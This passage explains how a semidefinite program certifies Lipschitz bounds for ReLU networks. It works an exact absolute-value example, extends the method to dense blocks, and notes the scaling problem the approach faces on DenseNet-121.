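A network for the absolute value shows how this helps. It computes $|x|$ as the sum of two units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product of the layer norms is 2, although the true constant is 1. Now let $\Delta z_1$ and $\Delta z_2$ be the changes in the two units when $x$ changes by $\Delta x$. Multiplying out confirms that

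$$(\Delta x)^2 - (\Delta z_1 + \Delta z_2)^2 = (\Delta x - \Delta z_1 + \Delta z_2)^2 + 2\,\Delta z_1(\Delta x - \Delta z_1) + 2\,\Delta z_2(-\Delta x - \Delta z_2).$$

The first term on the right is a square, and the other two are the ReLU inequalities, each multiplied by 2. All three terms are nonnegative, so the output changes by at most $|\Delta x|$, and the bound is exactly 1.

For a larger network, the solver searches for the smallest $K$ for which such a decomposition exists, choosing one non-negative multiplier per unit. The rest must be a sum of squares, which is a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix and makes the problem a semidefinite program.

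This argument does not require the layers to form a chain. In a dense block, the change in each unit's input is a linear combination of the changes in all earlier groups, and the squared 2-norm of the joined output is the sum of the groups' squared 2-norms. One can write both relations into the same program without using the concatenation bound. The program can then account for two groups that respond to different directions or are never steep at the same input.

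The obstacle is the size of the matrix, which has a row and a column for every unit. In DenseNet-121, the first ReLU layer of the first block alone acts on 64 maps of 56 × 56 pixels, or 200,704 units, so a full matrix for that layer has about 40 billion entries.
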